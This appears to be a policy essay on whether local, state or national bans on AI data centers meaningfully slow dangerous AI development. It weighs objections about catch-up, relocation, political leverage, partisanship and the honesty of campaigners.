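If construction resumes at its old rate, the ban causes a lasting delay but no jump in progress. If the company can catch up completely, the delay disappears and progress in the third year is four times what it would have been. The shortage of gas turbines and the limited supply of advanced chips make it unlikely that a company could catch up completely within a year. The objection is stronger against a pause on training that lets companies keep building, since they could stockpile chips during the pause and use them all the day it ended.

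Leicht has a nearly opposite worry. He expects a pause to hurt investors so badly that today's AI industry breaks up. Governments, or companies using methods that need fewer large data centers, might then restart the work in a form that is harder to regulate. The breakup and a catch-up can't both fully happen, because investors who have lost their money would have none saved for a building boom. The LessWrong reply argues that saved-up computing power matters little compared with the acceleration that will follow once AI systems can do AI research without people.

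### What data center bans leave alone

Masley argues that local bans on data centers mostly don't affect the training of advanced AI models, which is the work that worries him. He estimates that companies train their most advanced models at about a dozen sites, and he knew of no local refusal that had stopped such a site. Refusals mainly affect data centers that serve customers, so AI becomes slower and more expensive for ordinary people while training continues. Those people then see less of what the newest models can do, which may make them less likely to take the danger seriously. If restrictions push companies toward smaller, scattered buildings, governments will also find it harder to tell where training is happening.

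The AI companies' behavior is some evidence of how much the restrictions matter. Masley infers that the companies are not very worried, because they spend little on countering local opposition. Their new lobbying group with the unions suggests that they are more worried than he thinks, at least about statewide bans. But a company can worry a lot about the cost of serving customers without expecting its research to slow down.

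The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* warns that AI could become catastrophically dangerous before a shortage of new data centers holds it back, because methods keep improving.

A ban may also move work beyond the reach of the government that adopts it. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge gives the example of Singapore, which paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022 to save energy and land. Construction continued elsewhere in the region, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have together committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The example shows that data centers move easily, and it is evidence that a government can lose the ability to regulate or inspect the ones it turns away. It does not show that the work goes to less careful developers, since the same American companies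 are building the data centers.

A ban that slowed the leading American companies but left their rivals free to buy chips would help less careful developers. For this reason Masley makes an exception for a national moratorium with strict export controls, which he thinks might be good policy. Leicht doubts that export controls would be enough, because supply chains can move over time and even one country that refused to take part could become a haven for AI developers.

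Some critics on the left expect a moratorium to harm the people it is supposed to help. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* argues that it would probably worsen the concentration of wealth that its supporters want to stop. For example, if nobody else could build data centers, companies that already have them could charge more for their use, which would make those companies the bootleggers in Yandle's theory.

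### Leverage and political attention

Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* defends a moratorium by arguing that stopping construction is the only leverage people have to force democratic control over AI. Gage attributes a similar strategy to a faction she calls AI populists, who hope slowing construction will make room for a wider debate about power and wealth.

Leverage works only if the people who have it can offer to lift the restriction in exchange for something. A county can trade a permit for lower bills or quieter cooling fans, but it has no practical way to negotiate limits on how a company trains its models. Congress could negotiate those limits, which is the aim of the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. But the whole alliance would have to accept a deal that let construction resume, and the revolt against the Rockefeller talks suggests that many members would refuse.

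Supporters also hope that restrictions will get officials and voters used to controlling the industry. In the November elections, residents of ten states voted directly on questions about data centers. They backed restrictions or rejected projects in 44 of the 45 cases with complete results, according to the Center for AI Safety. A politician who saw those results would be less afraid of opposing an AI company. But a planning office that has learned to measure noise and water use still can't test whether an AI model would help someone build a weapon.

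Some people who fear AI would use local rules to spread their ideas. They suggest adding a clause to a county's data center ban that forbids companies to offer untested models in the county. A court might strike the clause down, but the lawsuit would make people think about what an untested model is. The clause could also give a developer's lawyers another reason to challenge the whole ban, and the residents who wanted the ban might not forgive the people who added the clause.

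Data center bans may also draw political attention away from better laws. Masley imagines an election between a candidate who wants strict rules for AI models and one who wants to ban data centers. He fears voters would see the second candidate as tougher on the industry. A politician who had supported a moratorium could claim to have done something about AI, and a later bill on dangerous models might look unnecessary.

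WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 House leaders responded to public worry about AI by scheduling a vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which concerns the electricity costs of data centers. Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies, not Congress, should be responsible for policing safety. The vote could let the House address voters' worry about AI without regulating any AI models.

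Politicians who only want to be seen to act are probably more likely to accept data center rules in place of safety rules than politicians who are already alarmed about AI. Sanders, for example, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence with Representative Greg Casar six months after he announced the data center bill. The Center for AI Safety also finds that newly elected officials who favor a pause on AI development tend to come from the Democratic Party's progressive wing, where support for data center moratoria is also strong.

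### Whether the issue will become partisan

Purser thinks a moratorium led by progressives could make AI safety look like a left-wing cause when it needs support from both parties. She also thinks it might instead push Republicans to think harder about the subject. Leicht expects moderates to condemn the moratorium because that is an easy way to show they are not against technology. He adds that radical demands usually help a movement by making its moderates look reasonable, but that the moratorium had no moderates to help.

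That was a fair description when he wrote, shortly after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill. By November, someone who disliked the moratorium could support Dario Amodei's proposed law instead. The moratorium may have made Amodei's proposal look more moderate, but he gave other reasons for making it.

Opposition to data centers has not followed party lines so far, but Teirstein and Yoder (2026) report in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* that some experts wonder how long this can last. Willson credits anger about data centers with helping Democrats win in the midterms, and reports that the party is expected to make regulating them a priority next year. That could lead Republican politicians to start defending data centers mainly because Democrats are attacking them.

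### The honesty objection

Masley objects most strongly to advocates who repeat claims they believe to be false, such as the claim that each question to a chatbot uses a bottle of water. He also criticizes an influential headline that led readers to think a data center's everyday water use had made taps run dry, when the story was about the center's construction.

He argues that warnings about superintelligence already sound extreme, so listeners need to be able to trust the speaker about ordinary facts. Bad statistics would also attract people who don't check them, who would be poor colleagues in a field that depends on careful judgment under uncertainty. He compares the situation with the 1930s, when someone might have foreseen nuclear weapons without knowing how governments would behave once they had them. If everyone with a strong view had used tricks to spread it, people would have been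 too committed to their own side to change course as they learned more.

People who fear that AI will cause human extinction are a small group with few votes, and much of their influence comes from being believed. If opponents caught them lying about water, journalists and legislators would have good reason to doubt what they say about AI. They therefore have a reason not to make false claims about water, even if they think preventing extinction would justify a few. Masley says he knows of no AI safety group that spreads such claims, so his objection is a warning about what these groups might do.

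It also doesn't cover every local complaint. Car crashes did increase near Meta's site in Louisiana. A person who finds a complaint convincing can repeat it honestly and has a reason to oppose the project whatever they think about AI. Masley believes most communities would allow data centers if they knew all the drawbacks and benefits. He may be right on average, but towns differ in how much tax they would collect and how much water they can spare.

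Some campaigners might tell the truth but hide their motive. A campaigner who opposes a data center out of fear of AI may talk to the zoning board only about noise. Neighbors who would be satisfied with a sound barrier may then feel used when the campaigner keeps fighting after the company offers one. The campaigner could avoid this by telling them about that fear at the start.

### Which objections apply to which choice

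The objections about a rule's effects matter when deciding whether to want the rule at all, but most of the other objections depend on what its supporters do.

| Objection | Welcoming the rule | Campaigning for it | Adopting its stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| It covers little of the danger | Leaves little to welcome | Makes the effort hard to justify | Makes the effort hard to justify |
| Work moves to less careful developers, or companies catch up later | Applies | Applies | Applies |
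| It takes attention from a better law | Hardly applies | Applies | Applies more, because voters learn to see AI as a problem of water and electricity |
| It makes AI safety partisan | Hardly applies | Applies if one party leads the campaign | Applies if one party is associated with the reasons |
| The alliance breaks up over the details | Does not apply | Applies | Applies more, because advocates have made no public case for the safety provisions |
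| It is dishonest | Does not apply | Does not apply to people who give their own reasons | Applies to anyone who thinks the reasons are false |

A person who fears AI can welcome a county's ban without much risk, but has little reason to campaign for it on safety grounds, because even a statewide ban would probably delay AI by only hours or days. A national moratorium with export controls could delay it much longer and is worth considering seriously. Anyone who campaigns for one should argue openly for the export controls and the safety condition from the beginning, because the rest of the alliance has the least reason to defend those provisions.

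The value of a broad alliance depends on what people who fear AI lack. If they already have a good law drafted and need only votes, allies with other motives are very useful. But some of them want measures that would be expensive and hard to keep in force, such as a treaty with China to stop the development of superintelligence. Voters would probably tolerate such measures only if they understood what AI companies are trying to build, and a campaign about electricity bills would not teach them that.
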